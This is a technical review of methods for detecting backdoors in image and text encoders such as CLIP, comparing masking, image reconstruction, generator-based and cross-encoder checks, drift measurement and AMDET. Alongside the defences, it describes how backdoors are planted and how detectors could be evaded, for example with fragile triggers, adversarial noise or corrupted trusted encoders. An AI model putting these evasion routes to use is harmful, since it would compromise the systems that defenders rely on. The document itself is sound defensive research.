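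A scan of the encoder alone would miss the backdoors in Jindal and colleagues' main experiments, because they aren't in the encoder. The contractor leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and trains a small additional network, which uses each image to generate part of the text prompt that CLIP compares it with. The trigger barely moves the image's embedding, but it changes the prompt so that the embedding of the attacker's chosen label moves towards that of the image. DECREE would find no backdoor in the encoder, and the encoder's weights would still match OpenAI's originals. A defender has to scan the whole system that the contractor delivers, including the parts that turn embeddings into an answer.

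## Checking one image by hiding parts of it, rebuilding it or asking another model

A scanner such as DECREE misses triggers that its search can't represent. A defender who checks each image as it arrives only has to decide whether the embedding fits the image, without reconstructing the trigger. The defender can hide parts of the image and see how the embedding changes, rebuild the image from the embedding, or compare the embedding with what other encoders produce for the same image.

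### Hiding the image square by square

The detector in *BackdoorIDS* uses only the suspect encoder and the arriving image. It works as follows:

1. Divide the image into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and blank them out one at a time, in random order, keeping a copy of the image after each step. Stop when three-quarters of the squares are gone.
2. Compute the embeddings of all the copies, about 190 in total.
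3. Average the cosine distance, 1 − cos, over all pairs of the first five embeddings, and multiply the average by a fixed factor s. The result is a radius.
4. Group the embeddings with DBSCAN, a program that puts two embeddings in the same cluster if a chain of other embeddings links them and no step in the chain is longer than the radius.
5. Flag the image if there is more than one cluster.

A clean photograph's embedding depends on many features spread across the picture, so each hidden square changes it only slightly. A triggered image's embedding depends almost entirely on the trigger. Hiding other squares barely changes it, and the trigger usually still works with a few of its own squares hidden. Once about half of the trigger is hidden, it stops working, and the embedding jumps from the attacker's target to one determined by the rest of the picture. The procedure stops when three-quarters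 of the image is hidden, because even a clean image's embedding changes sharply when almost all of it is hidden.

Here is an invented example with eight copies of each image, in which all the embeddings turn in the same direction:

| | Clean photograph | Triggered photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the first embedding, in order | 0°, 4°, 8°, 12°, 16°, 21°, 25°, 30° | 0°, 1°, 2°, 3°, 4°, 60°, 64°, 68° |
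| Average cosine distance among the first five | 0.0121 | 0.00076 |
| Radius, with s = 5 | 0.061, or 20° | 0.0038, or 5° |
| Largest step | 5° | 56° |
| Clusters | 1 | 2 |

(The real program also requires a minimum number of neighbours, which the example ignores.)

The radius comes from the image's own early steps, so the check detects a jump that is large compared with that image's usual drift. When the drift is steady, a step has to be about five times as long as the early ones to split the sequence, or about 16 times as long if s is 50. The check should miss weight surgery, because the surgery magnifies small movements of the target's embedding at every stage, which enlarges the radius along with the later steps, and because no part of the photograph acts as a trigger.

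### High recall, with many false alarms

*BackdoorIDS* compares the method with two others on test sets in which 5% of the images had a trigger. PatchProcessing rearranges or drops pieces of an image and counts how often a classifier changes its answer. DeDe tries to rebuild the image. The attacks included DRUPE, which keeps the embeddings of triggered images spread out like ordinary ones, and BadVision, which blends a trigger into the whole image to mislead LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes pictures in words. Each cell gives recall and then the false-positive rate:

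| Attack and encoder | Masking | DeDe | PatchProcessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet18 | 95.8% / 17.4% | 89.0% / 18.5% | 84.3% / 22.7% |
| DRUPE, ResNet34 | 82.8% / 19.2% | 69.9% / 20.9% | 74.7% / 25.1% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP ResNet50 | 93.1% / 28.4% | 70.2% / 25.3% | 63.1% / 31.8% |
| BadCLIP, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 95.8% / 25.8% | 55.1% / 28.0% | 83.0% / 26.8% |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% / 23.8% | 7.0% / 29.7% | 41.0% / 27.5% |

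Masking has the best recall in every row, but a service using it on 100,000 clean images a day would wrongly flag 17,000 to 28,000 of them. In the DRUPE test, masking caught 523 triggered images and raised 2,138 false alarms. If the system counts every flagged image as an error, accuracy on clean traffic signs falls from 75% to 56%.

The 109 triggered images that the method missed in the DRUPE test are less worrying because only 49% of them fooled the classifier, compared with 90% of those it caught. Only about 8% of all the triggered images both escaped detection and fooled the classifier.

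The default settings may be poor. With a coarser grid of 8 by 8 squares, the false-positive rate for BadCLIP on the ViT encoder fell from 25.8% to 6.7%, while recall fell from 95.8% to 86.4%. *BackdoorIDS* also reports that calculating the radius from more of the early embeddings brings the false-positive rate close to zero and keeps recall above that of the other methods. The random order of the squares hardly matters, since recall and the false-positive rate varied by less than two points over ten orders.

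The method needs no reference set while it runs, but someone has to choose s. The researchers set it to 5 for small encoders trained from scratch and to 50 for CLIP and LLaVA, after noticing that large models' embeddings drift less at first. They could see which value worked because they knew which test images had triggers. A defender with a new kind of encoder would need at least some clean images, similar to those the system will receive, to measure how many false alarms a given value causes.

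Heavy JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, is a more serious problem. On the CLIP ViT encoder, detection failed completely once the quality setting dropped below 40 out of 100. On the small encoder trained on CIFAR-10, recall fell only slightly at a setting of 20. The attack didn't succeed any more often there, because the compression had damaged the triggers and they no longer worked.

An attacker who knows the method could also make the trigger fragile. Suppose a trigger covers the whole image and fails as soon as one square is hidden. The first embedding then lies at cosine distance D from the next four, which are close together. Four of the ten pairs have distance D, so the average is 0.4D and the radius, with s = 5, is 2D. This radius is large enough to reach from the first embedding to the others, so the image passes. Such a trigger would be hard to use in front of a camera,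 where part of it could easily be lost, but could work for someone who uploads files directly.

Computing 190 embeddings instead of one takes about 0.03 seconds for a small image and 0.2 seconds for CLIP on a consumer graphics card. For LLaVA, the check adds 3.2 seconds to the 9.9 seconds the model takes to answer.

### Rebuilding the image from its embedding

Suppose a trigger in a photograph of a cat gives it the embedding of an aeroplane. A program that drew a picture from this embedding would draw something like an aeroplane, and comparing the drawing with the photograph would expose the backdoor. Hou and colleagues' detector, DeDe, works on this principle.

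The defender trains a decoder, a network that rebuilds images from their embeddings, on unlabelled pictures. An embedding leaves out most of an image's detail, so the decoder also receives a few small pieces of the original. During training, the defender hides 90% of each picture and adjusts the decoder to reduce the error, measured as the squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. When checking an image, the detector hides 99% of it, so the rebuilt version depends almost entirely on the embedding. The detector flags the image if the error is more than 1.5 times the average error in training. That margin has to allow for normal differences between pictures and for the extra error caused by hiding more of each one.

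Hou and colleagues tested DeDe against five attacks, on CLIP and on ResNet18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10. They compared it with DECREE and with ASSET, which needs a clean sample of the encoder's training data. When half the test images had triggers, the area under the curve was between 0.91 and 1.00 for DeDe and between 0.56 and 0.98 for ASSET.

Their recall and false-positive rates are less informative. These were 93.1% and 6.9% for BadEncoder, and 97.6% and 2.4% for DRUPE. Both pairs add up to 100%, as do nearly all the others in that test. Because half of the images were triggered, this means that the threshold flagged half of the images, but a defender wouldn't know the true share in advance.

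The researchers also adjusted the training for one attack, CTRL, which hides its trigger in the image's frequencies. CTRL gives triggered images embeddings far from those of any normal picture, so the researchers filled that empty region with the embeddings of random noise and showed the decoder more of each image. A defender who didn't know about the attack would have no particular reason to make these changes.

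Training the decoder on 50,000 small images took 71 minutes. Checking then takes about 0.02 seconds for a small image and 0.1 seconds for CLIP, which is slightly faster than the masking method.

### Whether the decoder needs pictures like the encoder's training data

The defender trains the decoder on their reference set of pictures, which these researchers call auxiliary data. *BackdoorIDS* says DeDe's effectiveness "depends heavily" on how closely these pictures resemble the encoder's training data. This would be a serious weakness, because someone who downloads an encoder often doesn't know what its training data looked like. But *BackdoorIDS* doesn't test the claim, since it trains every DeDe decoder on the same collection, STL-10.

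Hou and colleagues did test it. They trained one set of decoders on pictures from the collection used to plant the backdoor, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and another on STL-10. In the DEFUSE study, Chen and colleagues later retested both versions of DeDe, on larger images and with two more attacks. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing again scores about 0.5. In each cell, the first number is for similar pictures and the second is for out-of-distribution ones:

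| Attack | Area under the curve, half triggered (Hou and colleagues) | Area under the curve, 1% triggered (Hou and colleagues) | Area under the precision-recall curve (Chen and colleagues) | Recall (Chen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.981 → 0.993 | 0.978 → 0.983 | 0.67 → 0.65 | 69% → 70% |
| CTRL | 0.912 → 0.911 | 0.898 → 0.853 | 0.46 → 0.51 | 96% → 77% |
| DRUPE | 0.997 → 0.976 | 0.998 → 0.979 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 38% → 35% |
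| Poisoned captions, CLIP | 1.000 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.59 → 0.62 | 85% → 47% |
| BadCLIP | 0.925 → 0.798 | 0.903 → 0.936 | 0.52 → 0.52 | 80% → 15% |
| SSL-Backdoor | not tested | not tested | 0.52 → 0.51 | 71% → 28% |
| BLTO | not tested | not tested | 0.52 → 0.51 | 51% → 52% |

In the first two columns of results, changing the pictures makes little difference except for BadCLIP, where it lowers the score in one test and raises it in the other. This measure doesn't depend on what share of the images have triggers, so the two tests should roughly agree. Only 100 images in the second test had triggers, so the random choice of images could plausibly shift its result by about 0.03, but the out-of-distribution results differ by 0.14. Perhaps the decoders came from separate training runs, and one went better than the other.

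In the retest, the pictures again hardly affect how well DeDe ranks triggered images above clean ones. But recall drops sharply for four of the seven attacks, most of all for BadCLIP. If half the images had triggers, the precision figures for BadCLIP imply that the share of clean images flagged also dropped, from about 75% to 15%. DeDe couldn't recognize this attack with either set of pictures, and just flagged fewer images after the change. The threshold is a multiple of the error in training, so different pictures produce a different threshold. The defender can correct this by setting the threshold on clean images of the kind the system receives.

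The claim in *BackdoorIDS* is therefore too strong for the mismatches tested so far. But those mismatches were mild, because STL-10 has nearly the same categories as CIFAR-10, and neither study trained a DeDe decoder on images as different as X-rays.

Other researchers got much worse results from DeDe than its inventors did, and the reason isn't clear. With STL-10 as the reference set, Hou and colleagues report 97% recall and 3% false alarms against BadEncoder, whereas *BackdoorIDS* reports 89% and 18.5%. The encoder's training data can't explain the gap, because both encoders were trained on CIFAR-10. The images in use may explain part of it. The retest used house numbers, which look nothing like the animals and vehicles in STL-10, so the decoder may rebuild even clean ones badly. A defender has a better chance of noticing and fixing this mismatch between the reference set and the images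 in use than one involving the encoder's training data.

Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results in their retest to image size, saying that the original experiments used 64-pixel images and theirs used 224-pixel ones. Image size can't be the whole reason, since the original CLIP experiments also used 224-pixel images and detected the poisoned-caption attack perfectly.

The design has a clear weakness. The pieces of the original that help the decoder rebuild a clean image also help it rebuild a triggered one, and this hides the wrong embedding. A smaller trigger leaves more of the picture intact for the decoder to copy. On 32-pixel traffic signs, shrinking the trigger to a size of 4 lowered the detector's area under the curve to 0.82, while the attack still worked 96% of the time.

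### Redrawing it with a public image generator

Chen and colleagues' detector, DEFUSE, gives the decoder none of the original image. To make up for the missing detail, it starts from Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator already trained to produce realistic pictures from a text prompt. The defender trains a small layer that converts the suspect encoder's embedding into four vectors, which replace the prompt, and adjusts only the parts of the generator that process those vectors.

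A picture drawn this way may have the right subject in the wrong pose or place, so comparing pixels would be misleading. DEFUSE passes the original and the redrawn picture through a second encoder, DINOv2, and flags the image if the cosine between the two embeddings is below a threshold, 0.1 by default. For example, if a trigger on a photo of a cat causes the redrawn picture to show an aeroplane, the two DINOv2 embeddings differ and the cosine is low. Across three attacks, the area under the curve was between 0.61 and 0.74 with pixel differences and between 0.90 and 1.00 with DINOv2.

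The main tests used CLIP and a ResNet18 encoder. The researchers trained the generator on 900 ImageNet categories and kept the other 100 for the attacks on the ResNet18 encoder. The third column below is calculated from the reported recall and precision, assuming that half the images had triggers:

| Attack | Recall | Clean images flagged | Area under the precision-recall curve | Best other method |
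|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 85.2% | 20% | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| CTRL | 75.5% | 23% | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| BLTO | 86.8% | 20% | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Poisoned captions, CLIP | 98.0% | 8% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| BadEncoder | 93.4% | 17% | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| DRUPE | 80.2% | 15% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| BadCLIP | 92.2% | 19% | 0.90 | 0.78 |

DEFUSE does at least as well as the best of four other methods in every row, but its false-positive rate is about as high as the masking method's. It also works less well when triggers are rare. In one experiment, only 1% of the images had triggers and each method could discard at most 10% of the data. DEFUSE found 93% of the triggered images for the poisoned-caption attack but only 39% for BadEncoder, and that attack still succeeded 88% of the time after filtering. Training an extra classifier using 10,000 clean images raised recall there to more than 99% for all four attacks.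 The classifier is useful for cleaning a large collection, but a defender who has only one suspicious image can't train it.

Chen and colleagues also added up to 30,000 triggered images, about 3.3% of the total, to the generator's training data, and detection hardly changed. They suggest that the generator has already learned so strongly which pictures go with which embeddings that a few bad examples can't make it reproduce the trigger.

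They then used the generator trained on ImageNet to check kinds of images that ImageNet hardly covers:

| Images in use | Recall | False-positive rate | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 87% | 17% | 0.90 |
| Skin lesions | 97% | 8% | 0.98 |
| Aerial photographs, first collection | 80% | 2% | 0.96 |
| Aerial photographs, second collection | 89% | 10% | 0.95 |

This is a harder test than any used on DeDe, and the results are good. However, ImageNet was used only in the last stage of training. Stable Diffusion XL and DINOv2 had already been trained on much larger collections, which may have included some medical and aerial pictures. A method like this still needs training data that covers the kinds of images it will check. Most of that coverage now comes from the companies that trained the two public models, and the defender has little control over what they left out.

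The best threshold also changes with the images. Across several datasets, the typical DINOv2 similarity between originals and drawings explained about two-thirds of the variation in the best threshold. A defender could therefore set the threshold by measuring this similarity on a sample of the system's images. Clean images with several objects, crowded scenes or a lot of text tend to score lower, so a shop that sells posters would probably see more false alarms than one that sells chairs.

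An attacker with full knowledge of DEFUSE can add faint noise, at most 16 on a scale of 255, that raises the similarity between the original and the drawing. This lowered the area under the curve to 0.78, but adding random noise to the image before checking it raised the value to 0.90. The main drawback is that DEFUSE runs a large image generator for 20 to 30 steps on every query, so it suits a service that checks a few important images better than one that handles millions.

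### Comparing it with trusted encoders

A defender can skip the redrawing step if the second encoder's embedding can be compared directly with the suspect's. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, develops this idea. It starts from the observation that large encoders trained separately, on different data and for different purposes, tend to place the same images close together. It reports substantial agreement among eight such encoders and almost none among untrained copies of them. If a suspect encoder's similarities usually match those of two trusted encoders, a mismatch on one image suggests tampering.

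Model pairing for faces works on the same principle, with a linear translator between two networks. Here the translator is a much larger network, a 12-layer transformer. It takes the suspect encoder's embedding and those of the trusted encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2 by default, and converts them into vectors s and r₁, …, r_K of equal length. The compatibility score is

α · (1/K) Σₖ cos(s, rₖ) + β

where training sets α and β. A low score means disagreement. The training examples need no labels and no triggers. For each clean image, the program computes all the embeddings and trains the network to give them a high score. It then makes four false examples by mixing in embeddings from other images, and trains the network to score those low. The defender needs clean pictures for this, and the researchers used a part of ImageNet that the attacker had not touched.

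Chen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal version of this score, the average gap between true and false examples is at least the mutual information between the suspect's embedding and the trusted ones. Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one from the other. So the more the encoders normally agree, the easier it is to notice a mismatch.

A second theorem gives an upper limit on the error rates. If γ is the average gap and κ measures how widely scores scatter around their averages, then a threshold halfway between the two averages misses at most exp(−γ²/8κ²) of the mismatches and wrongly flags at most the same share of the matches. The paper notes that this always holds for scores between a and b, with κ = (b − a)/2. But γ can't exceed b − a, so with that κ the limit can't be lower than exp(−1/2), or 61%. The theorem is useful only if the scores scatter much less than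 their range allows, and the defender has to measure that scatter.

Both theorems also treat a triggered image's embedding as if it came from another image chosen at random. But an attacker can choose a target that resembles the images carrying the trigger, such as a different traffic sign when the trigger is on traffic signs, and the mismatch is then smaller than the theorems assume.

The experiments cover seven attacks on an image encoder called DINO, two on CLIP, and five kinds of adversarial noise. The average areas under the curve were:

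| Attacks | Platonic Defense | Decomp | Beatrix | DetectCLIP | DeDe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven backdoors in DINO | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Two backdoors in CLIP | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

The Platonic Defense isn't the best detector in any row, but every other method does far worse in at least one. This consistency helps a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect.

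The same design can repair an embedding instead of rejecting the image. A second version of the network learns to remove random noise from the suspect model's embedding, guided by the trusted embeddings. This moves a wrong embedding towards one that fits the image. For the seven attacks on DINO, it reduced the average attack success rate from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 77%. No other method in the comparison recovered as many correct answers, though one attack still succeeded 18% of the time.

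Each check requires running the trusted encoders as well as the suspect one. A repair also takes many passes through the added network. The usual procedure worked well with ten steps, which needed 36 passes. Two-step versions were faster but recovered only 11% accuracy against one of the attacks.

### If the second model is also tampered with

Masking needs no outside model, and DeDe needs only a decoder that the defender trains. DEFUSE and the Platonic Defense depend on public models that the defender didn't train and can't fully inspect.

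DEFUSE is probably more vulnerable to a backdoor in DINOv2 than to one in its generator. The generator receives only the suspect extractor's embedding. For a cat photograph containing the trigger, that embedding contains information about an aeroplane and little or nothing about the cat, so even a tampered generator would be unlikely to reproduce the right cat. But if the same trigger made DINOv2 treat the photograph as an aeroplane, the photograph would match the generated image, and DEFUSE would miss the attack.

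Chen and colleagues tested this kind of failure in their own defence. They used four trusted encoders to repair embeddings, adding AIMv2 and VLM2Vec to the usual two, and let the attacker corrupt some of them:

| Corrupted encoders | Accuracy on triggered images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0% |
| One, not SigLIP2 | 59–60% | 0% |
| SigLIP2 alone | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| Two, not SigLIP2 | 49–53% | 0–0.5% |
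| SigLIP2 and one other | 4–7% | 46–78% |
| The three others, not SigLIP2 | 34.3% | 3.9% |
| SigLIP2 and two others | 0.3–0.4% | 68–96% |
| All four | 0% | 100% |

Three clean encoders failed to outweigh a corrupted SigLIP2, so adding encoders doesn't work like a majority vote. When SigLIP2 was clean and the other three were corrupted, the system mostly resisted the corruption. The added network had evidently learned to rely on SigLIP2 more than on the rest. A defender could detect this reliance by corrupting each encoder in turn before deployment, and could then retrain the network to depend less on any one of them.

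In this experiment, accuracy also changed by at most 0.7 points when the suspect encoder received a triggered image instead of a clean one. The repaired embedding seems to come almost entirely from the trusted encoders. A defender who trusts them that much could consider replacing the suspect encoder altogether. The repair is mainly useful when other software already depends on the suspect's embeddings and would be expensive to rebuild.

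An attacker could plant a matching backdoor in DINOv2 or SigLIP2, but would then have to get the defender to use that copy. Poisoning images on the web is a more plausible route, because several developers may collect the same ones.

Besides being trustworthy, the second encoder must be able to make the distinctions that the defender wants to check. DINOv2 can tell a cat from an aeroplane, but its developers didn't train it to identify individual people. If a backdoor made a face network confuse Anna with Ben, DINOv2 might also give their faces similar embeddings, and the comparison would miss the error. To check a face network, the defender would need a second face network, and far fewer of those are public.

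## Text encoders whose neighbouring phrases shift

A text encoder's input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so a search can't adjust it gradually the way DECREE adjusts colours. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens. A defender who suspects a one-token trigger can try every token, but there are about 10¹⁴ three-token sequences and 10⁷⁰ fifteen-token sequences.

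### When two sentences count as similar

Text also has no equivalent of the pixel distance between two images. The nearest thing to a slightly edited photograph is a sentence with a synonym swapped in or one word changed, but changing one word can reverse the meaning. Adding "not" to a sentence, for example, should move its embedding, so this movement isn't a sign of tampering.

Clean encoders often move a sentence's embedding too little when the sentence is negated. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase. Eight of nine encoders placed the sentence closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two as equally close.

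Text encoders can place a negation closer to the original phrase than a paraphrase, partly because a negation changes one word while a paraphrase changes most of them. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed filter that uses cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. The filter missed all 56 changes of meaning, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which had a similarity of 0.96. But when Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the reversals moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons.

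A defender should compare edits of the same size. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) insert either an article or the word "not" at random places in a sentence and measure how far each insertion moves the embedding. In a good encoder, "not" moves the embedding further than an article does, but the opposite happened in FastText, an older model.

Text length also affects how well embeddings distinguish edits that change the meaning from edits that preserve it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) reports that edits that change the meaning moved the embedding further in 98–100% of long paragraphs, but in only 20–30% of short queries chosen to be difficult. CLIP mostly handles short captions, and *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) reports that adding a full stop to a query could change which images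 CLIP ranked highest. Synonyms and paraphrases changed the ranking much more.

Clean encoders are so uneven that no fixed limit on how far embeddings move would separate them from tampered ones. The defender needs to know how a clean encoder embeds the same sentences.

### A backdoor that damages its own target

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, made that comparison for the text encoder in Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image generator. They used an attack called Rickrolling, which trains only the encoder further, so that a trigger in the prompt, such as the character "6", makes the picture black and white. After the attack, the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat", which contains no trigger, produced a colour picture.

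They explain this by the two aims of the attacker's training. It pulls prompts with the trigger towards the target's embedding, and it tries to keep ordinary prompts where they were. The target itself then moves little, but the region around it has to deform to make room for the triggered prompts. To measure the deformation, Chen and Zhu first define the drift of a prompt x as the difference between its embeddings in the two encoders:

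Δf(x) = f_tampered(x) − f_clean(x)

They then choose a prompt x₀ and M similar prompts x₁, …, x_M, and calculate

g(x₀) = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖Δf(xᵢ) − Δf(x₀)‖ / (‖f_clean(xᵢ) − f_clean(x₀)‖ + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Ordinary local sensitivity divides by the change in the input. Words have no such distance, so this version divides by the distance between the two prompts in the clean encoder. The top of the fraction is the difference in their drift. If a whole region moves together, g is zero, however far it moves.

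Suppose the clean encoder gives "black and white photo" the embedding (1, 0) and "grayscale photo" the embedding (1, 0.2). If tampering changes these to (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.5), the drifts are (0, 0.1) and (0, 0.3). They differ by 0.2, so g is 1, and the distance between the phrases has doubled. If tampering instead gives both phrases the embedding (1, 0.1), the drifts are (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1). They also differ by 0.2, so g is still 1, but the distance between the phrases has fallen to zero. A high g can therefore mean that the phrases have moved apart or collapsed together, and the defender has to look at the distances to tell which.

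### How far the damage spread

For each style, Chen and Zhu combined 20 subjects, such as "a woman" or "a city", with six descriptions. The black-and-white set included "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo". The control set paired the same subjects with neutral descriptions, such as "studio photo". They found a prompt's neighbours by keeping the subject and swapping the description. For an attack whose target was a dog, they instead kept the description and swapped the subject, for instance "a puppy" for "a husky".

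The values of g were consistently higher around the target than around the controls. Chen and Zhu also measured each prompt's own drift as 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_tampered(x)). The average drift of target-related prompts was 9.43 times that of the controls when the target was black and white, 3.17 times when it was blurry, and 1.50 times when it was a dog. The ratios look large partly because the controls drifted very little.

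Styles are probably affected more because they apply to any subject. If an encoder represents "black and white" as roughly one direction shared by many prompts, a change along that direction moves the embeddings of all those prompts. In line with this, the drift around the style targets was concentrated in a few directions, while the drift around dogs was more spread out.

The black-and-white attack also made pictures match their prompts less well, as scored by a separate clean CLIP. Scores fell significantly more for target-related prompts than for the controls, and some fell by 0.10, about a third of the usual score. In an earlier test on general prompts, the average fell only from about 0.30 to 0.28, because few general prompts ask for black and white. The dog attack had no significant effect on the average score. Chen and Zhu point to larger losses among the worst-affected dog prompts,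 but the evidence is weak. The worst 5% lost at least 0.026, compared with 0.023 for the controls, and at the worst 1% the controls lost slightly more.

Two other attacks had similar effects. Nightshade, which poisons a generator's training data with mislabelled pictures, shifted the embeddings of prompts about cats, its target, more than those of the controls. In an image encoder with a backdoor aimed at lorikeets, the embeddings of pictures of other birds shifted slightly more than those of lorikeets.

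### What a defender can do without a clean copy

Both parts of the fraction use the clean encoder, so a defender can't calculate g without it. If someone has fine-tuned a public model such as CLIP, the original is usually available. The defender can then run a long list of phrases through both encoders and look for a topic whose embeddings have moved much more than the rest.

A separately trained encoder is a possible substitute if the defender first translates its embeddings into the suspect's space, as in model pairing for faces. In the bird experiment, Chen and Zhu did this with the rotation that best lined up the embeddings of unrelated pictures. Even after this translation, separate text encoders embed ordinary phrases differently, so a small drift could go unnoticed. Without a second encoder, a defender could compare regions within the suspect, such as by checking whether photographic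 styles are unusually close together or far apart compared with other groups of related phrases. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would probably cause many false alarms because clean encoders are also uneven.

Even with a clean copy, drift shows which phrases' embeddings changed but not why. Honest fine-tuning of CLIP on black-and-white photographs would move that region too. Chen and Zhu's example of honest fine-tuning used general captions, so it doesn't test this case. They also knew each target in advance and report no recall or false-positive rate for finding unknown targets.

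### Searching for a vector that overrides the prompt

AMDET, the detector that Wang and colleagues developed, looks for the trigger's effect instead. A text encoder looks up a vector for each token in a table, then repeatedly mixes the vectors so that each one reflects its context. Wang and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of the resulting N token vectors in a prompt:

(1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)

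For prompts with a trigger, the average was typically about 0.8, well above its level for ordinary prompts. The researchers call this feature assimilation and attribute it to attention, the mechanism that decides how much each token takes from the others. When a tampered encoder is given "zzzz a man with glasses", the other tokens take most of their content from the trigger, "zzzz". Suppose two tokens each take 0.9 of the trigger's vector and 0.1 of their own, and all three vectors are perpendicular and of length one. The cosine between the two mixtures is then 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. If each token instead took equal shares of the trigger's vector and its own, the cosine would be 0.5.

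Concentrated attention can't be the whole explanation, because attention in a clean encoder also concentrates on one token, the marker that opens the text. In their proof, Wang and colleagues assume that the marker contributes a short vector compared with the words, and that the trigger does not.

AMDET avoids the problem of discrete words by searching for a vector that needn't belong to any word:

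1. Take 4,000 ordinary prompts and insert the same extra vector v into each, right after the opening marker.
2. Adjust v by gradient so that the token vectors in each prompt become more alike, the prompt's embedding moves away from its original position, and the result differs from what a trusted "anchor" model gives for the same input.
3. Flag the encoder if, on test prompts, the average token similarity exceeds 0.8 in at least 99% of cases and the new embedding has a negative cosine with the original in at least 95%. The search must also pass a test of the shape of its solution, described below.

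One vector can stand in for a trigger of several tokens, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger's length. Recall on CLIP stayed above 90% for triggers of 1 to 15 tokens.

The main test used 1,800 tampered encoders and 1,800 clean ones that the researchers had fine-tuned on ordinary captions. Besides CLIP, it covered LongCLIP, which accepts longer texts, and SigLIP, which learns from captioned images in a different way. The ranges below cover backdoors whose targets were texts and backdoors whose targets were images. The false-positive rates are calculated from the reported precision, assuming equal numbers of clean and tampered encoders in each group:

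| Encoder | Recall | False-positive rate | Average time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 91–92% | about 13% | 5.6–6.3 minutes |
| LongCLIP | 95–98% | about 13% | 3.7–4.9 minutes |
| SigLIP | 79–80% | 0% | 5.6–6.4 minutes |

The average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real, was 89.9%. A scan took an average of 336 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Recall on CLIP stayed above 92% with prompts written for image generators, photo captions and sentences written by ChatGPT. Recall was still at least 96% when attackers tried to evade detection by training their encoders to keep the token vectors apart.

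AMDET needs the anchor, which can be the official CLIP or an earlier model from the same family, but it doesn't need the training data or a clean copy of the exact model. When Wang and colleagues removed the comparison with the anchor, recall dropped to zero. An anchor with the same backdoor would defeat the comparison, as a shared backdoor does in model pairing.

### Backdoor-like features in clean encoders

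The anchor matters because such a search also succeeds on encoders that nobody is known to have tampered with. Wang and colleagues found a vector in OpenAI's official CLIP that overrides the rest of the prompt. When they added it to different prompts, an image generator drew almost the same picture every time. They call this a natural backdoor feature and compare it to adversarial noise that works on any image. The vector may not be usable as an attack, since users type words and there may be no sequence of words with the same effect.

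To filter out such features, AMDET changes v slightly in two directions and records how well each altered vector works. The results usually form a smooth bowl around a planted backdoor, with the solution at the bottom, whereas the surface around a natural feature is irregular. The test requires at least 80% of the measured curvatures to be positive.

In a separate experiment on CLIP, raising this requirement from 60% to 80% lowered recall from 100% to 97%. If half the encoders were clean, the reported precision implies that the false-positive rate fell from 58% to 31%. That is still more than twice the rate in the main test, so a defender should measure the false-positive rate on clean encoders of the same design before relying on an alarm.

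*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a related search for text encoders used to retrieve documents. The search scores a vector by how far it moves the suspect encoder's embeddings, minus half of how far it moves a clean encoder's, so a weakness that both encoders share adds less to the score.

In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 40 public text encoders and found 868 "sticky tokens", which, when repeated in a sentence, pull its similarity to other sentences towards a fixed value. In one version of Sentence-T5, adding "lucrarea" several times to one of two unrelated sentences raises their similarity to about 0.8. Many sticky tokens are unused vocabulary entries or fragments of words from several languages, so poor training is a more likely cause than an attacker. A defender who tried every token in search of a backdoor would also find sticky tokens.

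### A rare trigger with common side effects

A tester is very unlikely to type an unknown three-token trigger by chance, but may well ask for a grayscale photo. Drift in ordinary phrases can therefore expose a backdoor even if no one finds the trigger. AMDET can recover the trigger's effect but doesn't show which ordinary phrases the attack has damaged.

AMDET would probably miss the black-and-white attack because it searches for a vector that replaces the meaning of the whole prompt, whereas this trigger changes the style and leaves the cat in the picture. The style attacks also caused the most drift, so the two checks complement each other.

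Both would miss an attack that changes only one token's entry in the table. Chen and Zhu tested such an attack and found that it barely changed the pictures from prompts without the trigger. Those prompts keep exactly the same embeddings because the rest of the encoder is frozen. AMDET inserts its own vectors instead of using the altered entry, so it would test only the unchanged part of the encoder. A defender with the original model could find this backdoor by comparing the two tables row by row.

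Disabling a trigger doesn't necessarily repair the encoder. Some defences edit the trigger so that it acts like an empty prompt. Chen and Zhu argue that this leaves the embeddings of other prompts almost unchanged, so "a black and white photo of a cat" could still produce a colour picture. They recommend retraining the encoder to match a clean one on a wide range of prompts, but many defenders don't have a clean copy.

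## When the test images do not resemble what the model will meet in use

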